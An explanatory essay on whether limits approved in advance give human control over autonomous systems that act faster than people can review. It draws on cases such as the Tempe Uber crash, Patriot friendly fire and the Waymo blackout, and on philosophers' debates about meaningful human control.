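# Ethical constraints approved in advance for autonomous systems that act faster than people can review

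## Decisions that end before a person can review them

A pre-approved ethical constraint is a limit that accountable people place on an autonomous system before it goes into use, and that the system then applies without further approval. "Autonomous" here means only that the system, once switched on, can act without operator intervention. Self-driving cars, shipboard missile defences, some armed drones and share-trading programs are all autonomous in this sense, and all sometimes have to act before a person could check what they are about to do. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have looked to approval in advance as a way to keep such systems within limits that someone is accountable for, though critics doubt that it amounts to human control.

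### The arithmetic of speed

A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres every second. In an emergency the average driver takes about 1.5 seconds to react, according to the Queensland Government's *Stopping distances*, so the car travels about 21 metres before the brakes come on. If a computer reacts in 0.1 seconds, the car travels only 1.4 metres. In both cases the car then needs just under 14 metres to brake (speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), at the deceleration of 7 m/s² that the Queensland Government assumes for a modern car with good brakes and tyres. If a child runs out 25 metres ahead, the computer stops the car after about 15 metres, but the human driver has only about 4 metres left to brake in and hits the child at roughly 42 km/h.

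Both reaction times vary a good deal. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026), a comparison of human and automated racing, puts drivers' typical reaction times at 600–700 milliseconds, which would cut the driver's loss to under 10 metres. It also reports a delay of 277 milliseconds in a student team's self-driving racing car, so not every computer reacts within a tenth of a second.

Current driving software does seem to need something close to that. *SWIFT* (2026) describes simulator tests in which developers delayed a driving system's commands. The system completed 372 runs successfully with no added delay, 344 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 110 with half a second, and six with a full second. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an even steeper drop, also in simulation. Its cars finished more than 90% of routes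 with delays of up to 100 milliseconds, but fewer than 10% at 200. These results suggest that such a system could not wait for a remote person to approve its steering. They don't establish how fast a driver has to react, because the tests delay every command, which is much harsher than one late reaction, and human drivers manage with slower reflexes by looking ahead.

At sea the distances are longer and the speeds higher. A missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses the last 2 kilometres in under 7 seconds. In a similar real case in early 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship. Carl Schuster, a former Navy captain, estimated that the missile was flying at about 600 mph and was some 4 seconds from impact when the ship's Phalanx, an automatic radar-guided gun, destroyed it (Lendon, *A Houthi missile was just seconds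 from hitting a US warship*). The burst of fire probably lasted 2 to 3 seconds. US ships usually stop such missiles at 8 miles or more. At 8 miles, this one would have been about 48 seconds away.

Financial markets are even faster. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) analyses nine weeks of message records from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. The quickest traders in the data responded to a market update in 29 microseconds, so about 50,000 such responses would fit inside a driver's 1.5 seconds. Much of this activity consists of races, in which public news makes a quoted price out of date and one firm tries to trade at the old price while another tries to do the same or to cancel the quote. Most often the winner beats the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. For the average large British share, a day's races added up to 0.043 seconds,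 and about a fifth of trading volume took place in them. Hardware has become faster since then. STAC, which runs benchmarks for the finance industry, has published a minimum of 13.9 nanoseconds from the arrival of market data to the start of an outgoing order, though the test involved almost no trading logic.

### Why live review fails

Live review fails when the decision window is shorter than the review time. The decision window is the time from when a system can detect the need to act to when action no longer helps. Review time is the time a person needs to notice, understand and approve or reject a proposed action.

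Review probably takes longer than the driver's 1.5 seconds. A driver who brakes responds to one hazard with one practised movement, whereas a reviewer has to understand what a machine proposes and judge whether it is right. If the reviewer is remote, transmission delay adds to that time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the typical one-way delay between its driverless cars and its remote staff as 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A question and its answer therefore spend 0.3 or 0.5 seconds in transit, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 or 7 metres.

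The time available for review is sometimes fixed by physics, but often it depends on people's choices. A car can gain time by slowing down, and a ship can gain it by engaging a missile earlier. In markets, the time depends largely on the exchange's own rules. Aquilina and colleagues trace the races between traders to exchanges that treat time as continuous and handle requests one by one. They estimate that a different design, such as frequent auctions that match orders in batches, would cut investors' cost of liquidity (roughly, what they pay to trade immediately) by 17%. Batches would hardly give a person time to inspect each order, but they would remove much of the reason to react in microseconds. So when a company or an army argues that its machine had to act before a person could review the decision, it is worth finding out whose choices left so little time.

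In computer security, the time available for human review can shrink quickly. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief cites an industry tracker of the average time between a software flaw's disclosure and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025 and to a day in 2026. The essay concludes that a human at the "decide" step can become a structural disadvantage. That may be true when several hundred repairs need review, but a day is still ample time to review one.

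There can be too many decisions for people to review even when no single decision is especially fast. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The assistants give advice when a car requests it, which the car may reject, and do not watch the cars continuously. Approving every manoeuvre would take at least one person per car, as many as driving the cars remotely. The same limit applies to the Phalanx gun. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a sailor normally controls the gun directly and switches it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can track.

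The other cause is a lost communication link, which can prevent a person from reviewing even a slow decision. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the examples of a robot searching underground tunnels for trapped miners and a torpedo on its way to disable a ship. In war, the enemy may cut the link on purpose. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the drones that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025, which could adjust their flight path after losing the pilot's radio signal. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that several driverless car companies said a car that cannot reach its remote staff in time will typically pull over to the side of the road, a response that someone had to choose beforehand.

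### What counts as a pre-approved constraint

If nobody can decide during the event, people have to decide beforehand. A pre-approved constraint is a limit on a system's actions that accountable people authorise before the system is used and that applies at run time without further approval.

For a driverless delivery van, "Deliver the parcels by noon" is a goal, because it says what to achieve but not how. "Show consideration for pedestrians" is a design guideline, because it is meant for the engineers and no sensor reading would count as a breach. "Never exceed 20 km/h within 30 metres of a school gate" is a constraint if someone with the authority to do so has approved it and the van follows it while driving. A remote operator who presses a stop button is making a live override, a new human decision that is possible only if there is time for it. Investigators who review the van's logs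 after it hits a pedestrian are carrying out an audit. They can assign blame or change the software, but they cannot prevent that collision.

A guideline can become a constraint with some work. CNA (2021), an American defence research organisation, collected 565 "risk elements" from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, and phrased each one as a question. A procurement office can turn such a question into a "shall statement", a requirement it can write into a contract and test. This is a real improvement on a list of principles, but a requirement that testers check only once, before delivery, does not constrain the system in the field unless something also enforces it during operation.

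Devitt proposes a broader document for military use, the "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. A commander works through simulated scenarios with lawyers and technical experts, with fast events slowed to a pace people can follow, and then signs off on what the system may do. The directive would cover the authorised types of mission, the terrain and weather, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, the division of responsibility between manufacturer and commander, and the records the machine must keep. Only some of these are constraints by the definition above. The others are useful, but they are goals, paperwork and preparation for an audit.

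Familiar devices help test the definition. A thermostat set to 20 °C runs for months without human review, and a person chose the number in advance, but 20 °C is a goal. The constraint in that heating system is the cut-out that shuts off the boiler when the water gets dangerously hot, regardless of the thermostat setting. A lift door interlock, which keeps the lift from moving while its doors are open, meets every part of the definition. It is also about as easy to implement as a constraint can be, because a switch can detect whether a door is open. A constraint against endangering pedestrians is harder to implement because no switch can detect whether a pedestrian is in danger.

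Rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may use force, are the hard case. They have the form of constraints approved in advance, since commanders approve them beforehand, they limit what soldiers do, and a soldier under fire does not ask headquarters for permission. But a soldier reads the rules with some idea of their purpose, may hold fire where they would allow a shot, and answers personally for the result. Copying the same text into a drone removes that soldier. Devitt accepts that orders to machines therefore have to spell out many more options and conditions than orders to people, which can leave room for interpretation.

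### In, on and off the loop

Writers on autonomy usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A person in the loop must approve each action. A person on the loop can override actions as they happen. A person off the loop, often called "out of the loop", can neither approve nor override actions once the system is activated.

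These labels fit decisions better than they fit machines. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but out of it for the missile's flight to the target, so the missile's classification depends on where one draws the loop. Some systems also let the operator choose. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a description of one that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop. According to Just Security, the maker of the Altius drone markets it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target. That would put the operator in the loop, by both design and standard operating procedure, even though the drone can carry out the whole mission by itself.

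Horowitz, whose former office at the Pentagon rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons, would drop the loop terms. He argues that they imply continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack, and he prefers to speak of human judgement before the use of force. He is right about missiles. For a car or a trading desk, however, it matters a great deal whether anyone can still stop the system, and the loop terms at least draw attention to that question.

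A person "on the loop" cannot oversee a decision in practice if the decision window is shorter than the time needed for review. This problem bears on the targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the doctrine foresees a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and that it gives the speed of future warfare as a reason why fully autonomous systems may become necessary. The same speed would leave the monitors little to do, so the systems would be constrained mainly by whatever limits the commanders had approved beforehand.

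### Predictability, oversight and adaptive judgement

People want a machine that acts this fast to be predictable, so that those who approve it and those near it can tell in advance what it will do. They also want oversight, meaning that accountable people can follow its conduct, correct it and answer for it. And they want it to have adaptive judgement, the ability to act well in situations nobody foresaw.

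A scenario in Just Security shows how keeping to an approved target can conflict with doing what the commander would want. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones keep strictly to the approved target, they turn back, which is predictable but may waste the mission. If they search for single tanks nearby, they may do what the commander would have wanted or attack something the commander never considered. Asking the commander would settle the question, but only if the radio works and the tanks stay in place until the answer arrives.

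Better planning helps only up to a point. Devitt acknowledges that the medical model, the advance care directive, has a poor record. Much evidence suggests that these directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition near the end of life changes quickly and in ways that few conversations anticipate. Detailed planning has also failed in war. At Goose Green, in the Falklands War, a detailed phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be confined to the functions for which planning does work. This is a fair argument for a lift, whose situations an engineer can list on one page, but it is much weaker for a drone over a battlefield, where the enemy has every reason to create a situation that the plan left out.

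## Why a supervising person often cannot intervene in time

A common safeguard for fast machines is to put a person on the loop, ready to step in when something goes wrong. Whether that works depends on how fast people step in, which researchers have measured extensively in drivers of partly automated cars.

### How long drivers take

In a typical takeover experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulator while the car drives itself until an alarm sounds or an obstacle appears, and researchers time how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. Their 520 mean takeover times, one for each group and condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*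 cites 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, with means between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds, and finds no agreement on a single figure for all situations.

Much of the spread comes from how much time the drivers had. In urgent situations, mostly with eight seconds or less to a collision, they took over in 2.25 seconds on average. With little or no urgency they took 3.95 seconds, because drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds. People were also a second faster the second time they took over than the first. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, so their average times are probably shorter than a driver would need in a first real emergency after months of uneventful trips.

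Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested takeovers without any urgency. Their 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system, then received a request to take over with no danger ahead. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, as the engineering magazine Eureka reported. At the simulated speed of 70 mph, a car covers about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 in the longer. The slowest driver could presumably have moved faster, since there was no need to hurry. But a car approaching its motorway exit would make the same kind of non-urgent request, so its designers have to allow for the 25 seconds.

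### The drivers hidden by the average

Suppose nine drivers take over in 2 seconds and a tenth, who is texting, takes 9.2. Their mean is 2.72 seconds, the same as in the meta-analysis, but a car that gives them all 5 seconds will crash with the tenth driver at the wheel. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that outliers, rather than the mean, determine the risk of collision. They also note that the published means leave out drivers who never responded at all. Many of the experiments had only about 20 participants, too few to catch the one driver in a thousand who has fallen asleep. Conditions with a longer mean tended to have a wider spread, so the mean gives some hint of how slow the slowest drivers are, but Zhang and colleagues decline to derive a safe time allowance from it.

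Takeover time is also measured only up to the driver's first touch of the controls, before it is clear whether the driver responded correctly. *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens after that. Volunteers read a scrolling text for about six minutes while a simulated car drove at 110 km/h. The vehicle in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead, while two faster cars approached in the left lane. Of the 113 drivers analysed, 50 hit something, usually the first of the faster cars.

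Those drivers had time to brake. The obstacle was 244 metres away, and at a deceleration of 7 m/s² the car needs about 67 metres to stop, so a driver could have waited more than five seconds and still stopped in lane. Many steered into traffic instead. On average, those who crashed also remembered less accurately which vehicles had been around them. The researchers chose this scenario because it had split drivers roughly in half in an earlier study, so the 44% crash rate does not predict how often drivers would crash on real roads. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* gives drivers five seconds on the grounds that this is enough to begin a takeover. The crashes suggest caution about that reasoning, because beginning a takeover is easier than completing it safely.

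People are worse at taking over when they have just been asleep. In an experiment by Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), reported in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, 24 people napped in a simulator and then had 30 seconds to take over. They took longer to respond after light sleep and made more driving errors after deeper sleep.

These drivers all got a usable warning, but in tests of two real cars, described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, the request to take over came on average only 0.56 seconds before one car left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did. Both times are shorter than the fastest mean time in the meta-analysis.

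### The test car in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crossing. A trained operator was in the driver's seat to prevent such a collision. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the source of the times below.

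| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 70 km/h | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Label changes between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle"; no collision predicted | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around | Still looking down |
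| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; too late to steer around; a one-second block on braking begins, with no alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Block continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Block ends; alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 63 km/h, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It also discarded the record of her movement each time it reclassified her, so it kept failing to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

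Uber built in the one-second delay because its engineers feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The car waited whenever avoiding a collision seemed to need more than 7 m/s² of braking. If braking within that limit still couldn't prevent the collision a second later, the car would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. The operator was supposed to handle such emergencies. Yet braking at 7 m/s² as soon as the system recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force. The braking limit was a constraint that people had set in advance, and it relied on a supervisor who could spot the danger without being alerted and act within about a second.

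The operator was streaming a video on her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. This finding supports human supervision, but the investigators also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine too little because it usually works. According to the research they reviewed, people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had a camera pointed at her, but supervisors said they rarely looked at such footage.

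The Volvo's built-in automatic emergency brake might well have done better than the supervisor, but Uber had disabled it, partly because its radar and the radar in Uber's driving system could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. The brake avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

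### Approval without the means to refuse

A supervisor can watch closely and still miss a problem by accepting what the machine displays without checking it properly. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it can affect even someone who has to approve every action.

The Patriot, an American air defence system that fires missiles from the ground, shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) recounts the first case. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the system began to track a British Tornado jet returning to base. The symbol on the crew's radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically,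 but received no answer. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing both airmen in the jet.

The board of inquiry found many causes. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world and were so broad that a jet descending to land could match them. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably in its power supply, that its crew did not know about. The battery had no codes for a second identification mode. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew knew less about the airspace than they should have. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

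This crew had the authority to fire and gave formal approval. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found they had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. Informed approval also requires that the person know enough to recognise a mistake, have time to look for one, and be free to say no. A minute might have been long enough, but the crew had almost nothing to check the machine's classification against. Even the unanswered query was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because the computer already used a missing reply as one of its criteria for a hostile missile.

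More approvers did not help in the second case. In April 2003 operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, and its pilot was killed, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. SpaceNews reports that another battery locked on to an American F-16 between the two shootings. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements in that phase of the war. The percentage is rough, because two shootings at that rate imply only about 11 engagements, but it is still too high for a system with people in the loop.

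### When every car asks at once

Waymo's driverless cars can stop and ask remote staff for confirmation. This seems to remove the time limit, since a stationary car can wait. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo's cars already had a rule to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these confirmations out of caution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, the first signals failed around noon without much trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55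 pm.

In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more between noon and 11 pm. Not all of those stops were at dark signals, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The cars also crossed over 7,000 dark signals that day. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, writes of "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, which probably confuses stops with cars. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, an ambulance lost 40 minutes, and Waymo cars got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that one city employee spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline.

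Queues can grow suddenly. If 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 40 requests a minute. Few cars wait long when 35 requests arrive each minute, but at 50 the backlog grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait seven and a half minutes. Staffing for an ordinary day works as long as cars run into difficulties independently of one another, but a power cut gives hundreds of them the same difficulty in the same hour.

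Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. That seems right, because each request for human confirmation was reasonable on its own. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests, but its fix was largely to have cars ask less often, by adding a way to mark a whole region as blacked out.

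### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The extent of these measures depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context.

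This comes close to describing informed approval, and it requires much more than listing someone on a duty roster. But the Article sets no minimum time for a decision and no ratio of staff to machines. A regulator could argue that a stop button nobody can reach in time is not effective oversight, but would have to win that argument case by case.

The EU AI Act's human-oversight requirement does not apply yet. The EU has postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts. It will not directly cover many of the fastest machines, because the Act exempts military systems and leaves cars to separate vehicle-approval rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account.

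### Where supervisors do help

People supervise much better when the decision can wait. People decided to suspend Waymo's service, though doing so an hour earlier would have helped more. After the Tempe crash, Uber kept its test cars from driving themselves on public roads until December 2018. It then let Volvo's emergency brake run alongside its own system and gradually removed the one-second delay.

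The Tornado inquiry also pointed to decisions that people had more time to make. The aircraft might have taken a different route if planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were. The senior officer who reviewed the findings recommended that every aircraft test its identification system with a controller after take-off. This check could have revealed the fault long before the Patriot crew had one minute to decide whether to fire.

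Designers can sometimes also slow the fast decisions down. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors to give drivers more time. Exchanges can pause trading. In the sleep experiment, the simulated car came to a standstill if nobody had taken over after 30 seconds, so a driver who failed to wake up would have caused a stop rather than a crash. Stopping works well on an empty rural road like the one in the simulator, but in San Francisco stationary cars held up the ambulance.

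## Whether approval in advance counts as human control

If supervisors often can't step in, it matters whether people can control a machine by deciding beforehand what it may do. Writers on this question often use the phrase "meaningful human control" for the demand that people control an autonomous system well enough to be answerable for what it does. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, when he called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. He wanted such control over each attack but said little about what it would involve. Other writers have since applied the idea to medicine and driverless cars, and UN negotiators on autonomous weapons now speak of "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

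### The argument for yes

Someone who thinks advance approval is enough can argue as follows:

1. Before they use a machine, people have time to deliberate about what it should do.
2. They can set bounds on what it does.
3. They can foresee the range of results that is possible within those bounds.
4. Someone who starts a machine under these conditions controls it, even if nobody can intervene afterwards.
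5. People can fairly be made to answer for what they control.

It would follow that the people who approve a machine's limits control it and answer for what it does.

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that approval in advance counts as human control for weapons that run off the loop. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and holds that people need to be only in the policy loop. If control required a person in the firing loop, he argues, nobody would control an anti-tank mine or a long-range artillery shell, and armies would have to give up missile defences they have used for decades. He therefore calls the demand for direct control over each attack a disguised ban.

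### Time to deliberate

People have more time to deliberate before a launch than during an attack, but they also need something useful to deliberate about. Slowed-down simulations are meant to provide this, and a commander works through them before signing Devitt's advance control directive. The simulator speeds up the missions of slow machines, such as an underwater surveillance robot, because hardly anything happens for long stretches and the commander's attention would drift. For a swarm, in which many machines act at once, Devitt suggests running numerous simulations at high speed and showing the commander how the results vary. She also describes a wargaming tool that corrupts sensor readings and delays messages, so that planners can see which orders go wrong as a result.

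Devitt models her directives on medical ones, which carry more legal weight if the patient was well informed and had sustained conversations with a medical team than if there was only one conversation. Misleading or insufficient information can undermine a directive's validity. Devitt applies the same standard to commanders. An officer who received only the facts that suited someone's agenda has not really approved anything, even if they signed the directive.

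Devitt admits that the analogy between a patient's directive and a commander's is flawed, and the biggest flaw is about consent. A patient who refuses resuscitation accepts a risk to her own life, but a commander who signs a directive accepts a risk mostly to other people, such as a farmer who hasn't consented and whose tractor looks like a tank on radar. Devitt replies that the commander also risks legal blame and moral injury, the psychological harm of having taken part in a wrong. That gives the commander a reason to be careful, but it doesn't supply the farmer's consent. The commander's signature can make her answerable for the farmer's death, but it can't make his death permissible as a patient's signature can permit doctors to let her die. Permission has to come from elsewhere, such as the laws of war or, for a car, the public authority that allows it on the road.

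Relatives and doctors who read a patient's advance directive at the bedside can notice that she didn't have the current situation in mind when she wrote it. When an autonomous system acts faster than people can review, nobody is there to interpret its pre-approved constraints in this way.

### A decision about a particular person

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues that nobody may take a human life without an informed and considered human decision about that life, "in each and every use of force". On his view, approval in advance fails this requirement because it isn't a decision about the particular life being taken. The person deciding must also have training, information, accountability and enough time to deliberate. Someone who has to approve a stream of targets at speed may be no better than an automaton, so Asaro would agree that rushed supervision is worthless.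 His remedy is to not build weapons that leave no time to decide, rather than to have people decide earlier.

Asaro's reason is that the laws of war need interpretation. Civilians lose their protection from attack if they take a direct part in hostilities. According to guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, this depends on whether an act is likely to do enough harm, would do so directly, and is meant to support one side against the other. A man with a rifle outside a village may be a fighter or may be guarding his family against looters. A commander who approved the targeting rules last week knows nothing about him. Asaro adds that an officer can pass the authority to kill only to another responsible person, whom the officer must then oversee. A machine is not a responsible agent, so it can't receive that authority, even if it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

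Wood denies that the commander hands any decision to the machine, arguing that machines execute processes and decide nothing. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing still controls the grenade, even though he accepts that civilians may be inside. This is a good reply to Asaro's principle as worded, because ordinary weapons already kill people whom nobody considered individually. But the soldier is looking at the building when he throws the grenade. An approval given hours earlier and many kilometres away involves much less awareness of the particular target, and Wood accepts that precautions must increase with distance in space and time. Asaro's objection is most persuasive for weapons aimed at people. It has little force against a gun that shoots down missiles, unless the gun mistakes a crewed aircraft, such as a Tornado with two men aboard, for a missile.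 Asaro would let treaty negotiators debate exemptions for missile defences.

The two also disagree about what to do with a machine that recognises targets better than people can. Asaro would have it advise the human who decides. Wood thinks this can be the worse arrangement. He distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out what a user has already decided, from "will-offloading" systems, which take over the user's choice. His main example of offloading is software that recommends targets. Because the recommendation comes first, it shapes the analyst's later thinking. Analysts who trust the software more than themselves end up as "meat-robots pressing buttons" who approve every strike without controlling any of them.

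The 2003 Patriot case, in which the crew had about a minute to decide, suggests that Wood is right about this danger. But his distinction depends more on how people behave than on the type of machine. He accepts that good design and training can keep an advisory system from making the decision in effect. Conversely, a commander who accepts an autonomous weapon's default settings without considering them has handed over the choice just as completely, but before the launch.

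### Bounds and foresight

Wood's example of a well-bounded machine is an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a heavy farm vehicle. The people deploying it can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. They can also require matching readings from several sensors before it attacks, and load a list of markings that identify things it must never strike. Physical limits help too, since a weapon that carries a single grenade can't bring down a tall building.

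So people can set real bounds, but those bounds may still be far too loose. One limit Wood mentions is having a weapon switch itself off an hour after launch. If it flies at 100 km/h, it could by then be anywhere in an area of about 31,000 square kilometres, slightly more than Belgium. If it switches off after six minutes, the area shrinks to about 314 square kilometres. A commander can know useful things about the smaller area, such as where the farms are.

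Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), explains why foresight matters for responsibility. An operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by listing what a device will do in normal use, and the operator accepts responsibility by switching the device on. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. Advance approval of an autonomous system relies on a similar list of what the system will do.

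A list of constraints approved in advance is no longer reliable if the machine changes its own rules during use. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had altered its own settings since delivery. The error is also not a defect in the usual sense, because a machine that learns this way has to make errors. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because no one controlled or could foresee what the machine did. He thought society would have to live with such gaps or stop using learning machines, and he considered stopping unrealistic.

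Wood takes the option that Matthias dismissed, at least for weapons. He assumes that the system does not learn in the field, and suspects that armies should not deploy systems that do. This avoids the problem with the lift, but a machine that has stopped learning can still surprise the people who approved it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies, and also classified new photographs correctly. It was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. Anyone who approved it on its test results would not have known that it might mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf.

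More testing gives only limited assurance. If a machine gets through 1,000 independent simulated runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or one failure in every 330 uses. This estimate holds only if the simulations resemble the places where people will use the machine.

Wood can accept all this, because he doesn't think unpredictable results remove control. He argues that someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun and uses it with gross negligence. This view keeps the shooter responsible, which seems right, but it also makes control easy to achieve. Showing that a weapon is under control in this sense therefore does little to reassure people nearby, who would want to know whether the approval was negligent.

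### Responding to reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set a more demanding standard. They start from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia doesn't respond to reasons, and a brainwashed person's motives are not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions for controlling a machine, called tracking and tracing.

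Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that bear on them, in a range of possible situations and not only the one that occurs. It must detect any children at the target, without detecting any who aren't there, and act as the responsible people's reasons require. The wolf classifier fails this test despite its good results, because it would have given the wrong answer if the background had been different.

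Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The standard example is a drunk driver, who is in no state to control the car when it crashes but is still responsible because he decided to drink before driving.

Advance approval fits the tracing condition well, and the two philosophers say that control need not be close to the action in space or time. The tracking condition is harder to meet. The philosophers judged that the robots of 2018 would fail it if they attacked without supervision in an unstructured environment, because those robots could not apply the legal tests of necessity, distinction and proportionality or adjust to what they encountered.

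Wood objects that no law requires a weapon to respond to reasons, and that people control plenty of things that can't. Suppose he sets his office thermostat to 72°F (22°C), and a colleague whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous is coming to visit. That is a moral reason to turn up the heat, but the thermostat has no access to it. In a more elaborate version, the thermostat works out how warm Wood feels and adjusts the room to suit him. He is wearing a thick sweater, so it cools the room, which is bad for the colleague. Wood says that the thermostat was under his control throughout and that he simply forgot about his guest. (This smarter thermostat may use machine learning to get better at judging how warm he feels. If it does so in the office, it looks a lot like the kind of system that he excludes elsewhere.)

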